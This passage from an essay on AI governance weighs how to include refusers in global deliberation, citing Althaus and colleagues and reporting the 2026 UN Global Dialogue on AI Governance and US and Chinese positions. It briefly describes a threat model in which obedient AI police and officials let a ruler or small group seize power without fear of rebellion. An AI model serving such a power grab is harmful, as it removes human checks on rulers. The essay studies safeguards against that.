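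Small, reversible decisions lower the stakes of each vote, so losers have less reason to walk out. They also let people learn from mistakes. But reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change, as Hanson's argument implies. A person who wants a permanent result can also agree to every small step while preparing a large one in secret.

No voting rule can restrain someone who has overwhelming force, as the Bolsheviks showed in Petrograd. Until now, rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could rebel, as they did in Bophuthatswana. A ruler whose police and officials were obedient AI systems would not face that risk. Althaus and colleagues also fear that one person or a small group with a superintelligent AI could do enormous harm without controlling a state.

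If several countries had AI of similar strength, they might deter a refuser, and limits on outcomes could then work somewhat like an arms treaty. They might also be unable to intervene inside one another's borders, so separate domains would exist even if nobody had chosen them. If one side were far ahead, the others could only hope that it kept its word. A global authority strong enough to defeat every armed refuser would be the most valuable thing for a refuser to capture, as Weimar's emergency powers were for Hitler.

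Althaus and colleagues therefore focus much of their work on measures to take before any deliberation begins. They want tighter control of the chips that AI needs, better protection against theft of the models, and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. These measures could stop fanatics from gaining the means to overrule everyone else, though they would not change fanatics' minds. Their effect also depends on who applies them. One reader pointed out that if an AI company won the race to superintelligence, its chief executive or board might end up in control by default, even in a liberal democracy.

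### Governments that decline to talk about AI

No government has had to decide whether to join a long reflection, but many have had to decide whether to join international talks on AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to bind anyone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that it gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The UN has 193 members, but a missing delegation doesn't prove a refusal, since small governments cannot staff every meeting.

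The United States is the most important reluctant participant. It declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and opposed global governance more sharply at the UN Security Council later that year (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US still took part in Geneva at working level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty.

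Washington's opposition then grew louder. A White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). But in the same week the United States and China disclosed their first dialogue on AI. The American side proposed that the two governments notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

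The United States has therefore refused a particular forum and a particular result, but it has not refused to reason about AI. It resembles the Yellow Vests who shunned the Great Debate, except that it has far more power. It is not a spoiler in Stedman's sense, because it has not used violence to stop the talks. Its reasons may be sincere, but they also suit its interests. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A country in that position loses little if the talks fail. An agreement among all the other countries would not cover most of this computing power.

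China has been more welcoming. It does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It has also founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined in July 2026, though no major Western democracy was among them. A government can support global talks partly because it expects to shape them.

Voting against a resolution is also different from refusing to talk. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union both objected. Yet the EU had argued in Geneva for a credible scientific basis for policy. The 79 governments in favour were 58 per cent of those voting yes or no, but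 41 per cent of the UN's members.

The Geneva talks required very little of governments, but some still feared what such talks might lead to. In a long reflection, the United States and China would have to forgo technology they could build, possibly for centuries. The American proposal on incidents suggests that powerful states will accept a narrow measure against a shared danger more readily than a forum in which everyone has a voice. The UN dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate includes no later sessions.
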